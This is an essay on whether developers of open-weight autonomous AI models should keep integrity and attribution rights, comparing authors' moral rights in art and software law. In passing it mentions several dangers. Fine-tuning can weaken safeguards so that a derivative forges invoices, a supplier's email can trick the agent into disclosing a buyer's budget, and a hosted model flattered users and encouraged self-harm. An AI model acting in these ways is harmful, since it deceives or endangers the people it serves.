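# Should developers keep integrity and attribution claims over autonomous models they release?

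## What a developer gives up on releasing a model, and what it may try to keep

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output, can be downloaded by anyone. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines, study it, alter it and pass it on, so the developer loses physical control of it. The developer may still want its name to stay attached to the model and want other people to leave some of the model's behaviour unchanged. Painters and novelists have similar wishes about works they have sold, and many legal systems protect those wishes as moral rights, which are personal to the author and separate from the right to earn money from the work. Whether AI developers should have similar rights is unsettled, and the question has become more practical now that they release models that carry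 out long tasks with little supervision.

Amazon's cloud-computing arm released the model Ergo on 1 December 2026. According to Gillin's *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (2026), Ergo can take a design document, work through the steps of building the software, check the result and determine when the task is complete. The licence lets anyone run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute Ergo for free, subject to an acceptable use policy that lists prohibited uses. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German guide to the release, the licence is generous, but Amazon wrote it for itself and it does not count as an open-source licence. Ergo is therefore only open-weight, like most public releases, in which developers usually share the weights but keep back the training code and data (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). A developer that writes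 its own licence can also include integrity and attribution claims in it.

### From one model to many

Suppose a developer, Larkfield, releases Porter, an autonomous model that handles purchasing. A user tells Porter what a workshop needs, and Porter searches catalogues, writes to suppliers, compares offers and places the order. Larkfield has trained it to ask a person before spending more than a set sum and to refuse requests to forge invoices. These are safeguards, meaning behaviour or components that a developer puts in a model to limit harm. Dunmore, which sells software to hospitals, becomes a downstream developer by downloading Porter and changing it.

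Dunmore starts with fine-tuning, which is further training of a released model. Dunmore trains Porter on examples from hospital purchasing records. For each example, the training program compares Porter's output with the output Dunmore wants and adjusts the weights slightly to make that output more likely. Because fine-tuning starts from Larkfield's weights, Porter keeps most of its abilities, and Dunmore avoids the cost of building a model from scratch, which runs to hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models.

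Dunmore then merges this version of Porter with one that someone else has fine-tuned to write good Spanish. The simplest method takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding numbers, *w* = *a*·*w*₁ + (1 − *a*)·*w*₂, where *a* sets how much each version contributes. Finally, Dunmore compresses the result by quantization, which stores every weight with fewer digits. A model of Ergo's size, with 1.1 trillion weights, takes up about 2.2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 0.55 terabytes at 4 bits. The rounding slightly changes some of the model's answers.

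Dunmore publishes the product as Porter Clinical. It is a derivative model, a model made by altering, merging or compressing a released one, and other people can now make derivatives of it. Chains of derivatives grow quickly. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in a 2026 report that Constellation Research quotes.

Dunmore may also have weakened Porter's safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data had this effect. Porter Clinical might forge an invoice that Porter would have refused to, and nobody at Dunmore would know until someone asked it for one.

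### Why release cannot be undone

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can decide who gets access, watch how people use it, and roll a release back, because users can reach the model only through the developer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year. When the paper was written, people were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

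A developer can lose the ability to withdraw a model within hours of releasing it. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it the same day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had by then downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere. Hosting sites can take such copies down, which stops many casual users, but they can't remove copies on private disks.

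Larkfield also cannot push repairs to downloaded copies of Porter, as it could to a hosted model. If it learns that a cleverly worded email from a supplier can make Porter disclose a buyer's budget, it can publish corrected weights, but Dunmore has to notice them, download them, and repeat its own fine-tuning, merging and compression. Nothing obliges Dunmore to do this, and Larkfield cannot see how many buyers are exposed. It also cannot rely on any filters it shipped with Porter to screen requests, because a downloader can leave them out.

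A developer that keeps a model closed can therefore still publish it later, but it cannot undo publication. Some developers respond by releasing models in stages. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese developer Z.AI, describe how the company first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then offered broader access, and published the weights last. Once the weights are public, a developer can control the model only through what it built into them beforehand and what it can persuade or compel other people to do.

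### A work that goes on acting

A buyer who cuts down a painting or paints over it may distress the painter, but the altered painting only hangs on a wall, whereas an altered Porter goes on placing orders. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) observe in *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents can now make purchases, send emails and run code, and that after an accident investigators have to work out which system acted and on whose authority. Released models can also act in these ways for long stretches. In September Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models a little over four months behind closed ones in the length of task they can complete, and found that either kind was adequate for work of less than eight hours.

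Suppose Porter Clinical orders the wrong grade of surgical glove for forty hospitals. The mistake might come from Larkfield's original training, Dunmore's records, the Spanish version that a stranger made, the rounding, a hospital's vague instructions or a supplier's misleading catalogue, but the supplier sees only a name at the foot of an email. If Larkfield trained the model to give its name and version when asked what it is, the altered model may keep giving Larkfield's name after changes that Larkfield never saw. Unlike a slash in a canvas, those changes can't be seen by looking at the weights, which look like any other file of numbers.

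Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models tend to pass through many hands, often in several countries, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm. Tse and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both treat it as legally unresolved who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Larkfield therefore worries, as no painter does, that people will blame it for what its work does years after release. It also invited strangers to change the work, which few painters do.

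### Two claims, four interests

An attribution claim is a developer's claim to be named as a model's source, or not to be named as the source of what it did not make. The chip maker NVIDIA makes the first kind of claim in its Open Model Agreement, which requires people who distribute a derivative to keep the original attribution notices and, if the release came with a notice file, to include a statement that NVIDIA licensed the model. The two kinds of claim can conflict, because a notice that credits Larkfield for Porter may also lead hospitals to think that Larkfield vouches for Porter Clinical.

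An integrity claim is a developer's claim that others should not alter a released model in ways the developer objects to. It need not cover every change, so Larkfield might welcome the Spanish and the compression and object only to the loss of the spending check. An integrity claim differs from a restriction on use because it limits how people change the model, not what they do with it. A rule against using Porter for fraud is a use restriction, which a hospital could break with an unaltered copy. A rule against removing Porter's refusal to forge invoices is an integrity claim, and a researcher could break it without defrauding anyone.

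Four different interests could lead a developer to press an integrity or attribution claim. We can tell them apart by changing small details of the story.

In the first hypothetical case, Dunmore strengthens Porter's safeguards and sells the result as entirely its own work. The hospitals benefit. Larkfield loses only the credit for making most of the product, and a line in the documentation would restore it.

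If Dunmore instead keeps Larkfield's name on the product and trains the model to haggle by insulting suppliers, the damage is to Larkfield's reputation. Dunmore could fix this by retraining the model or just by removing the name. Crediting Larkfield, which was the whole remedy in the previous case, makes the damage worse in this one.

Removing the developer's name from a model does not make third parties any safer. If Dunmore removes the spending check and every mention of Larkfield, a hospital can still lose its budget, even though no one will blame Larkfield. The missing name may even leave the hospital worse off, because when Larkfield publishes a warning about Porter, the hospital will not know that the warning applies to the model it uses. The harm can be far worse. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic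 sexual abuse material of children.

The last interest is commercial advantage. A rival might train its own purchasing agent on Porter's outputs, and Larkfield would lose customers even if the rival credited it and kept every safeguard. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights*, warns businesses to expect licence terms aimed at this kind of loss, such as limits on commercial use and volume, and bans on using a model or its outputs to improve a competing one.

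Real licence terms usually serve more than one purpose. A rule that products must display the developer's brand gives the developer both credit and free advertising. An acceptable use policy may protect strangers from harm and the developer from bad publicity. Developers have an obvious reason to describe commercial restrictions as safety measures, so a clause's label is weak evidence of its purpose. What would satisfy the developer is better evidence. If Larkfield would drop its objection to the missing spending check in return for a fee, the purpose of the objection was not to protect hospitals.

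### Claims that a developer holds and duties that it owes

That test points to a further distinction, between a claim and a duty to the public. The holder of a claim chooses whether to enforce it. Larkfield can enforce its claims against Dunmore while overlooking the same conduct by a favoured customer, or it can sell permission or do nothing. Larkfield cannot set aside a duty it owes to the public, even by agreement with Dunmore, and a regulator or an injured person may be able to insist on it.

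A developer's own preferences and a public body's call to prevent misuse can lead to the same control. Larkfield may publish a list of prohibited uses because it dislikes certain customers. Tse and colleagues report that China's national cybersecurity standards committee has called on model providers and open-source communities to specify prohibited uses to prevent misuse. The two lists could be identical, but different parties would have the authority to shorten them.

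Sometimes the purpose also changes the design. To catch a rival that has copied Porter, Larkfield might hide an identifying mark in the weights and keep the test for it secret, so that the rival cannot find and remove the mark. An investigator tracing the forty bad glove orders could use the mark only with access to the test. Either arrangement would place some of the burden on other people. Bengio and colleagues caution that broad tracking of models could expose legitimate researchers and users to surveillance.

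Altering a model can also shift responsibility for it to the company that makes the changes, but an integrity claim would stay with the original developer. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model becomes its "provider", with a provider's obligations, once the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The more Dunmore changes Porter, the more of the responsibility it takes on, while Larkfield would keep its integrity claim and have more to object to.

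### The controls, and the question

Licence terms are conditions that people accept in return for permission to use the weights. A watermark is a statistical or hidden signal in a model's outputs that a detector can find, so that someone who receives a suspicious email could tell that Porter produced it. A fingerprint is a feature of a model's weights or answers that helps show that another model descends from it, as Porter Clinical does from Porter. A provenance tag is a readable or cryptographically signed record of where a model or an output came from. Statutory duties are obligations that a legislature places on developers, people who alter models, or sites that host them, whether or not they agreed.

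Larkfield chose to publish Porter, knowing that it could not take the model back. Should it still keep a right to decide when its name appears, and a right to object to what Dunmore made? If so, someone has to say which of the four interests justifies each right, and which control would serve that interest without unfairly burdening Dunmore, the hospitals or anyone else downstream. Where the reason is the hospitals' safety, it may be a mistake to rely on a right that Larkfield is free to waive.

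## Authors' moral rights: what they protect and why

In most countries, a novelist who has sold the copyright in a book can still insist on credit as its author and object to a rewrite that would damage their reputation. Larkfield's wishes for Porter resemble these moral rights, which have been part of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, since 1928.

### What the treaty protects

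Authors' moral rights are in Article 6*bis*, which delegates added to the Berne Convention at a conference in Rome. The current text first gives authors the right "to claim authorship of the work". A painter could use this right against a gallery that hangs her picture under someone else's name. Authors who publish anonymously are still protected, because another article lets the publisher enforce their rights until they come forward.

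Authors can also object to "any distortion, mutilation or other modification" of the work, or to "other derogatory action" in relation to it. Derogatory action need not change the work itself, as when an advertiser plays a hymn over pictures of a strip club. The treaty's 1928 wording, printed in the *Year book of motion pictures* (1930), covered only changes to the work. According to a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand, France pressed for more protection when the treaty was revised in Brussels in 1948, and the delegates agreed to broaden it.

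Under the Berne Convention, an author can object to a change only if it "would be prejudicial to his honor or reputation". A publisher can therefore correct a novelist's spelling, but probably cannot add a chapter praising a dictator. The words "would be" allow the novelist to object before readers have turned against the novelist. The treaty does not specify whether a court should judge prejudice by the author's feelings, the public's opinion, or both.

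Both rights are independent of the author's economic rights and continue "even after the transfer of the said rights". After the author's death they must last at least as long as the economic rights, which for most works means fifty years or more. However, countries that did not protect every moral right after death when they joined may let some of them lapse. Neither right requires registration. Each country chooses its own remedies, so one court may order an owner to restore a work where another would award money or require a label.

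### False attribution and waiver

A novelist may also want to keep their name off a book they did not write. Article 6*bis* has no express rule on this, but some national laws do, such as Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which includes a separate right against false attribution.

American authors have to rely mostly on trademark and advertising law. Geddes, in *The New Art Forgers*, describes how Stephen King used these laws in 1992 against the makers of a film marketed as "Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man". King had sold the film rights to his short story in 1978, so the makers were entitled to adapt it. He objected that the title implied he had taken part in the film or endorsed it, and he testified that reviewers had treated the film as his personal failure. The court ordered the makers to stop using his name in that way but let them say, truthfully, that they had based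 the film on his story, even though King might have preferred no credit at all.

An author without a famous name can find it harder to get help. Jane Friedman, who writes about publishing, found books on Amazon that falsely carried her name and appeared to be written by an AI model. Amazon at first refused to remove them because she had not registered her name as a trademark, but took them down after she went to the press.

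The value of a moral right depends a good deal on whether the author can give it up, either by assigning it to someone else or by waiving it, which means promising not to enforce it. Bambauer and Woods (2024), in *AI, Artists, and Anti-Moral Rights*, note that British authors cannot assign their moral rights and that French moral rights are perpetual and inalienable. British authors can still waive theirs in a signed document, and so can Canadian authors. French courts refuse to enforce a general waiver made in advance, although an author can approve a particular change.

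At Brussels, the French delegates wanted the treaty to make moral rights inalienable. Article 6*bis* does not use the word, though the treaty does use it for an artist's right to a share of the price when a work is resold. Countries have taken the omission to mean that they may let authors waive their moral rights.

People who favour inalienable rights point out that a large publisher can put a waiver in its standard contract, and a first-time novelist has little power to refuse it. But a ban on waivers also prevents deals that an author would welcome. A sculptor might happily let a shopping centre decorate a work every winter for a higher fee, but the centre would have less reason to pay that fee if it could not rely on the sculptor's promise not to object.

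### Ribbons on sixty geese

The Canadian artist Michael Snow made *Flight Stop*, a sculpture of a flock of sixty geese that hangs from the ceiling of the Eaton Centre, a shopping centre in Toronto. According to the Art Canada Institute's *Flight Stop 1979*, the work comments on photographic illusion and on how readily viewers suspend disbelief. Snow supervised the installation, and a plaque named him as the artist, but nobody had consulted him about decorations.

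In 1982 the centre's staff tied large red ribbons around the geese's necks for Christmas and printed a goose with a ribbon on posters, banners and shopping bags. An account by CIPIL, an intellectual property centre at the University of Cambridge, describes the dispute that followed. Snow complained repeatedly without success, so he asked the Ontario High Court for an interlocutory injunction, a temporary order made before a full trial. He relied on a section of the Canadian Copyright Act that closely followed the Berne wording of 1928.

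Both sides agreed that Snow was the author and had never consented to changes. They disagreed about whether the ribbons distorted or modified the sculpture and whether they would harm his honour or reputation. Snow argued that they made a naturalistic composition look ridiculous, like earrings on the Venus de Milo. Three art experts supported him and said the ribbons turned the work into kitsch. The centre found a well-known artist who considered them a "joyful Christmas statement" and thought no less of Snow. It also argued that he had known the work would have a commercial use, that the court should treat his claim much like a libel claim, and that the section was unconstitutional.

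In *Snow v. The Eaton Centre Ltd. et al*, the judge, O'Brien (1982), found for Snow and held that the section gave authors more protection than libel law does. He read the words "honour or reputation" as leaving some room for the author's own judgment, as long as it was reasonable. He found Snow's view reasonable because other respected artists and people who knew the field shared it. He ordered the centre to remove the ribbons, but the bags and banners could stay because Snow had not asked the court to stop the rest of the advertising campaign.

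Snow did not have to show that anyone's opinion of him had fallen. The only artist who testified for the centre said their opinion of Snow had not. But the ruling was a temporary order with nine short paragraphs of reasons, and the lawyers had found no earlier case on the section, so it is weak authority for a general test.

In 1988 Canada's Parliament made it easier to protect paintings, sculptures and engravings by treating any distortion or modification of them as harmful to the artist. For other works, authors still had to prove harm, and in 1995 a federal court required objective evidence of it. In that case, *Prise de parole v. Guérin*, a publisher had printed a cut version of Doric Germain's novel in a school anthology without permission. The court accepted that the cuts distorted the novel, but it rejected the moral rights claim because Germain had shown only that he was disappointed,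 not that the cuts had harmed his honour or reputation.

### A colour version of *The Asphalt Jungle*

John Huston directed *The Asphalt Jungle*, a black-and-white crime film, for the American studio MGM in 1950 and wrote the script with Ben Maddow. Turner Entertainment later acquired the rights and made a colour version, which the French television channel La Cinq planned to broadcast in 1988. Huston had campaigned against colourising old films, but he had died the year before. His children and Maddow sued in Paris.

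Huston's heirs and Maddow argued that adding colour distorted a film whose makers had composed and lit it for black and white. Turner answered that Huston and Maddow were not its authors in law. Both had worked for the studio, and American law treats an employer as the author of what its employees create. If American law determined authorship, Turner owned all the rights in the film, and nobody had a moral right to enforce.

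The first court stopped the broadcast. In 1989 the Paris Court of Appeal applied American law and reversed that decision, provided the channel warned viewers, who could turn down the colour on their sets. On 28 May 1991 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned the appeal ruling. It held that the French rules protecting a work's integrity apply in France wherever the work first appeared, and that the right to invoke them belongs to the people who created the work. It sent the case to the Versailles Court of Appeal, which found for Huston's children and Maddow in 1994.

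The 1991 judgment therefore established who could object, and left the Versailles court to decide whether the colourisation was objectionable. It also meant that an American company could not rely on contracts made in Hollywood forty years earlier to show the film in France. Weiss (2026), in *The Moral Dilemma of France's Moral Rights*, calls French protection "particularly strong", and the Huston case is a good example. Turner had not destroyed anything, and anyone could still watch the black-and-white film, whereas visitors to the Eaton Centre could not see the geese without ribbons while the ribbons were on.

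### The narrow American law

Huston's family would have had no comparable claim in the United States. The country joined the Berne Convention in 1989, and at first Congress insisted that trademark law, state law and parts of the existing Copyright Act already protected authors enough. In 1990 it passed the Visual Artists Rights Act, which gives some artists rights of attribution and integrity. The act applies to paintings, drawings, prints and sculptures in a single copy or a signed edition of 200 or fewer, and to photographs produced only for exhibition. It does not cover films, books or works made for hire, and the rights generally end when the artist dies. *The Asphalt Jungle* was a film made for hire and Huston had died, so each of these limits would have ruled out a claim.

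Snow would have had a better chance, because *Flight Stop* is a unique sculpture. But the Eaton Centre could have argued that the ribbons were part of how it displayed the work, since the act exempts some changes that result from public presentation. An artist can waive the rights in a signed document that identifies the work and the uses it covers. The act is stronger than the treaty's wording in one respect, because it lets artists prevent the destruction of works of "recognized stature", while Article 6*bis* does not mention destruction.

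Bambauer and Woods report a consensus that the act falls short of what Berne requires, and they find the same reluctance to protect moral rights in other American laws. In 1988 Congress required distributors of altered versions of certain classic films to label them and state that the original creators had not taken part, but it repealed the requirement four years later. In 2005 Congress protected companies that make software for skipping objectionable scenes at home, although film directors were furious.

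The Supreme Court has also limited attribution claims. Fox let the copyright on a television series about the Second World War lapse, and the film company Dastar edited the series and sold it under its own name without crediting Fox. Fox sued under trademark law and lost in 2003. The court reasoned that allowing such claims would let a company keep some control over a work forever, even after its copyright had expired. An American author can still sue over a false credit, as King did, but suing over a missing one is much harder.

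American authors who keep their copyright have another way to protect a work, because copyright includes control over adaptations. When a Texas church performed the musical *Hamilton* in 2022 with Christian themes and anti-gay remarks added, its author, Lin-Manuel Miranda, used his copyright to get damages and an apology. He could do so only because he had not sold that right, and authors who still have it are the ones who least need a moral right.

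Bambauer and Woods think the American approach is unnecessary. They point out that British and French law let a film company own the copyright while the director keeps moral rights, and they see no sign that this has reduced creative output. Because they compare legal rules and do not measure how many films each system produces, their argument shows that the two kinds of right can coexist, but not that coexistence has no drawbacks.

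### The work as part of its author

The oldest justification for moral rights treats a work as an extension of the person who made it. Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that a book is its author's speech to the public through a publisher, so anyone who prints it without permission speaks in the author's name without authority. French and German jurists developed broader theories in the nineteenth century. André Morillot, who introduced the term "moral right" in France, thought a work exists complete in its author's mind and that the visible painting or book extends the author's person into the world.

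The usual argument for moral rights is that authors put some of their personality into a work by creating it, which forms a lasting bond between author and work. On this view, someone who mistreats the work injures the author, and the law should prevent that injury. If this is correct, it explains why moral rights survive a sale, since people can't sell their personality along with a canvas.

Each step is open to question. Writers in this tradition have variously used "personality" to mean a person's identity, inner self, dignity, freedom or reputation. The legal scholar William Fisher has called such theories "too abstract and thin". It is also unclear how a personality gets into an object. Rembrandt and Rubens had assistants do much of their painting, and Marcel Duchamp chose a factory-made urinal and called it art. Perhaps choosing an object is enough. By that standard, a person who spends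 thirty years laying out a garden has surely put as much of themselves into it, yet they have no right to stop the next owner from paving it over.

Even if the bond exists, the author should not necessarily win, because a person who repaints a picture may also put their own personality into the result. Courts are also wary of compensating people for feelings about objects. In American law, someone who carelessly destroys a family heirloom generally does not owe damages for its sentimental value, and authors who lose a manuscript are treated no better.

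Two modern defenders have tried to make the theory more precise. Justin Hughes says an author has an interest in being the source of a work, in having meant something by it, and in having expressed something of their own. Neil Netanel relies on Kant and emphasises autonomy. He argues that people need to choose what they say to others, and that an altered work can make them appear to say something they did not choose. This defines the injury without claiming that part of a person is inside a painting. But it also narrows the right, because an altered work does not misrepresent the author if everyone knows that somebody else changed it.

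The injury can feel personal. Geddes recounts the case of the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, who regards the handwriting in her comics as intimate and as much a part of her as her name. Far-right activists used her style to make cartoons that promoted genocide and Holocaust denial. Some of her readers believed the cartoons were hers, and she received so many late-night calls that she had to change her phone number. She described the result as "a shadow version of me". But the cartoons went from an insult to a disaster because people thought she had drawn them, and that is a matter of reputation.

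### One altered work and the value of the rest

Henry Hansmann and Marina Santilli gave an economic version of the argument from reputation in a 1997 article. Buyers judge an artist partly by the works they have already seen. When an owner spoils one of these, the artist's other works may lose value too, and the owner has no reason to consider that loss.

Suppose a painter has sold forty pictures and has twenty more in the studio. A hotel owns one of the forty and wants to cut it down to fit a wall, which it values at $3,000. Visitors will take the mutilated picture for the painter's own composition, and each of the other fifty-nine pictures will lose $200 in value, for a total loss of $11,800. If the painter has no right of integrity, the hotel will cut the picture anyway. If the painter has the right, the hotel must buy a waiver. The painter will want at least $4,000 to make up for the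 loss on the twenty unsold pictures, so the hotel will leave the picture alone.

The same figures show a weakness in waivable rights. If cutting the picture were worth $6,000 to the hotel, the hotel could pay the painter $5,000 to waive the right, and both would gain. The other thirty-nine owners would lose $7,800 between them without being consulted. A right that its holder can sell protects other people only as far as their interests match the holder's.

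It is also doubtful that an alteration harms reputation in the way the law usually requires. To win a defamation case, a person must normally show that someone made a false statement about them. A hotel that cuts a painting has made no statement about the painter. If visitors do draw the wrong conclusion, a label saying the hotel altered the picture might correct it. The painter would then need only a right to an accurate label, not a right to stop the change. Bambauer and Woods recommend something close to this for the United States. They advise campaigners to stop appealing to authors' natural rights, to argue from incentives and money, and to use trademark law against false credits.

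In a 1976 case, the comedy group Monty Python sued the American broadcaster ABC for heavily editing their programmes, and the judges disagreed about whether labelling the edited versions would be enough. Judge Lumbard doubted that a short disclaimer could undo the impression left by a broadcast, because viewers could not compare it with the full version. Judge Gurfein agreed that Monty Python should win but thought a suitable notice would satisfy trademark law. Lumbard's doubt seems right for an audience that sees a work once and in passing, but weaker for buyers who have time to read a label and can easily find the original.

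Changes can also help an author. According to Geddes, 80 million copies of *The Lord of the Rings* have sold since 1938, nearly a third of them in the three years when the film versions came out. This suggests that a law against all unapproved changes would block many that do authors no harm, and that the test of prejudice in Article 6*bis* is useful. It doesn't show that authors should lose the power to object, because the film-makers had licences.

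### What the public has at stake

The public also has reasons to want accurate credit. Geddes points out that an author's name helps readers find the kind of book they like, and that architects and engineers must put their seals on building plans so that others know whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong. False credit can also distort people's understanding of the past. In the 1930s the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren sold a Rotterdam museum a forgery that an expert had declared to be "every inch a Vermeer". Once people knew it was forged, critics noticed that its figures' hollow eyes resembled those in celebrity portraits of the 1930s. Until then, anyone who used the painting to study Vermeer was studying twentieth-century work instead.

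Authors and their estates do not always protect the public's interest in knowing who wrote a book. After the horror novelist V. C. Andrews died, her estate and publisher kept selling a ghostwriter's books under her name. The estate was unlikely to object to sales it was taking part in. A rule against misleading buyers would protect that interest better, because neither the author nor the estate can waive it.

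Integrity raises a harder problem, because the public may want a work to stay as it is or may gain from a change. In *Against Moral Rights* (2009), Amy Adler argues that the right of integrity endangers the art it is supposed to protect. She contends that artists have long made new works by altering and even destroying old ones, and that art sometimes needs to be free of its maker's control. In 2003, for instance, the British artists Jake and Dinos Chapman drew clown and puppy heads on a set of Francisco Goya's etchings of war. They owned the prints, and Goya had been dead for 175 years. Under a perpetual right like France's, someone acting for Goya might still have had grounds to object.

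Defenders can reply that consent often solves the problem. In 1953, Robert Rauschenberg asked Willem de Kooning for a drawing to erase, and de Kooning reluctantly agreed. But artists are unlikely to consent to changes that criticize them. A better reply is to limit the right to works that exist in only one copy. The Chapmans used one set of prints among many, so the public lost little and gained a new work, whereas nobody can undo the erasure of a unique drawing. On that reasoning, the case for protecting Snow's geese was stronger than the case for protecting Huston's film, although French law protected the film.

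Adler's objection is much weaker against attribution, since requiring the Chapmans to say which marks are theirs would not have stopped them from drawing. Giving credit still takes work, because someone who combines hundreds of sources has to keep track of them all. Many authors seem to think credit is worth that work. They use Creative Commons licences to let strangers copy and often alter their work for free, but most of these licences still require attribution.

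## Whether the grounds of moral rights reach a trained model

Lawmakers have already decided how far moral rights should cover software, the closest existing thing to a trained model. In Britain, the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* excludes computer programs from both the right to be named as author (section 79) and the right to object to derogatory treatment (section 81). France let programmers keep a limited right to object. It is unclear whether a court would treat a model's weights as a program, but the lawmakers' reasons are still useful because they were considering works that other people would need to change.

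### Why programmers have weaker rights than novelists

When the House of Lords debated the British exception in December 1987, Baroness Birk proposed removing it from the clause on naming authors and asked whether it breached the Berne Convention. The official record, Hansard's *HL Deb 10 December 1987 vol 491 cc313-67* (1987), shows that Lord Beaverbrook, replying for the government, thought naming programmers would cause more problems than benefits. He said that nobody who wanted a cricket score from teletext, a news service on television screens, needed to know who had written the software. Lord Lloyd of Kilgerran added that the owners of a program could not modernise or improve it without the consent of everyone who had worked on it if such consent were required.

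Beaverbrook's example is a poor reason to refuse all credit, since a credit line in the manual would have been enough. Lloyd's point about alteration is better, but the clause he was discussing dealt with attribution.

In 1985, a French Senate committee treated integrity and attribution differently when it proposed rules for software. *La loi relative au droit d'auteur et la protection des logiciels* (Centre du droit de l'entreprise, 1985), a collection of documents on that year's law, includes the committee's report. The committee considered the rights of integrity and withdrawal particularly ill-suited to software. It questioned what they would mean to a programmer and feared that they would obstruct sales, because employees would keep them after the employer had acquired all the economic rights. It proposed to leave employees only the right to be named, which they could waive by contract.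 It also wanted copyright in software to last only 25 years, partly because during a longer term nobody else could improve a program without the owner's agreement.

The French parliament then barred software authors from opposing adaptations, unless a contract provided otherwise, and rewrote the rule in 1994. Under the new version, article L121-7 of the Intellectual Property Code, the author may not withdraw the program or oppose its modification by someone who has acquired the right to modify it, "where it is not prejudicial to his honour or reputation" (French Business Law's translation). A contract can only improve the author's position. Jolibois (1994), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Lois constitutionnelles*, told the Senate that the exception for honour and reputation was kept because Article 6*bis* of the Berne Convention requires it. Britain is bound by the same treaty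 but gave programmers no right to object to modifications. Beaverbrook told the Lords that he believed the bill met the country's treaty obligations, but he was defending only the exception to the right to be named. A European directive of 1991 left programmers' moral rights to each country, subject to the treaty.

The reasons legislators expected people to change software all apply to Porter. Dunmore downloaded it in order to change it, and Larkfield published it knowing that people would. But Lloyd was worried about an owner who has to track down hundreds of programmers, whereas Dunmore would need to ask only Larkfield, which could consent in advance. His objection therefore counts heavily against giving moral rights to each of Larkfield's engineers, but less heavily against giving one to Larkfield. The objection becomes stronger again further down the chain, where someone who wants to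 improve Porter Clinical might need permission from Larkfield, Dunmore and the stranger who taught the model Spanish.

### Looking for the author

Moral rights traditionally protect a person, and Larkfield is a company. In France its engineers would have a better claim than the company, because under the 1994 law only the economic rights in an employee's program pass to the employer. In Britain, even if Parliament had never excluded software, the engineers could not use the right to be named against anything their employer had authorised if the employer was the first owner of the copyright.

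It is also doubtful that the engineers wrote Porter in the sense that moral rights require. In February 1988 the British government added computer-generated works to the exceptions. Beaverbrook justified this in Hansard's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Bill [H.L.]* by saying that moral rights are concerned with "the personal nature of creative effort", and that a person who merely makes the arrangements for a computer to generate a work has made no such effort. Training a model looks rather like making such arrangements. Larkfield's engineers gathered the data and started the training program, but the program calculated the weights, and no engineer could say why a particular weight has its value.

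But an author need not produce every detail. A&O Shearman's *Ownership of AI-generated content in the UK* explains that, under UK law, people who select or gather detailed concepts or data can be authors if they are responsible for the creative choices. Suppose one engineer wrote two hundred sample negotiations to teach Porter to bargain firmly without bluffing. She made creative choices, and traces of them probably survive in how Porter bargains. If she had trained the whole model alone, it would be reasonable to call her its author.

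Most large models have hundreds of such contributors. During the British debates, Lord Howie of Troon made a similar point about *The Economist*, where several people rework articles until they fit the magazine's style. He said nobody could identify the sole author of such an article "because he does not exist". Another peer quoted Stephen Williams of *Reader's Digest*, who asked whose integrity was at stake in a work like that if not the publisher's.

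A developer could use that question in its favour, because Larkfield also turns many people's work into one product with a consistent manner. French law recognises a collective work, which a company initiates and publishes under its own name and in which the separate contributions merge, and it makes the company the first owner of the rights. But the British publishers wanted exemption from their contributors' moral rights, not moral rights of their own. They largely succeeded, since the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* exempts work made for newspapers, magazines and encyclopaedias. Treating a company as an owner is a convenient way to decide who can sell and license a work, but it does not give the company a personality that an alteration could injure.

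The argument from personality fits people who make small models much better than it fits large developers. In *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who adapt image models out of personal interest and share the results. One was a hair designer whose model generates Afro hair textures. A model that someone has tuned on a small set of pictures can recognisably reproduce that person's style, and the people in the study wanted both credit for the originality they had added and legal ownership. If personality justified moral rights in models, the hair designer might have a stronger claim than the company that spent millions on the base model, and could perhaps use it against that company.

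### What the makers choose

Larkfield might answer that it chose Porter's character. Before training, it wrote a description of an agent that is polite to suppliers, careful with other people's money and unwilling to deceive anyone. Its staff then wrote examples of that conduct and scored Porter's answers against the description, repeating this until Porter behaved roughly as intended. The French justice ministry told a member of parliament in 1983 that software could bear the imprint of its authors' personalities through the originality of its composition. If an accounting program can bear that imprint, a model whose makers spent months deciding how it should treat people can more plausibly do so.

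A model's intended character is probably its most author-like feature, and it helps arguments like Netanel's, in which an altered work seems to express something its author never chose to express. Porter's refusal to forge an invoice conveys something about what Larkfield considers acceptable. Someone who meets a version of Porter that forges invoices could reasonably think that Larkfield had changed its mind.

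But much of what Larkfield chose was not meant to express anything. It added the spending check to stop hospitals from losing money, much as a toolmaker fits a guard to a saw. Removing the guard is dangerous, but it does not distort a message from the toolmaker. Larkfield's written description also remains intact whatever Dunmore does to the weights, and anyone can compare it with the altered model. The injury Netanel describes therefore depends on people mistaking the altered conduct for Larkfield's choice, and an honest notice may prevent that mistake.

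### Reputation and the public

Reputation is the ground that transfers most easily from paintings to models, since a company can have a reputation without having a personality. Hansmann and Santilli's reasoning about a painter's other pictures applies to Larkfield with little change, because a hospital that has a bad experience with an altered Porter may avoid everything else Larkfield makes.

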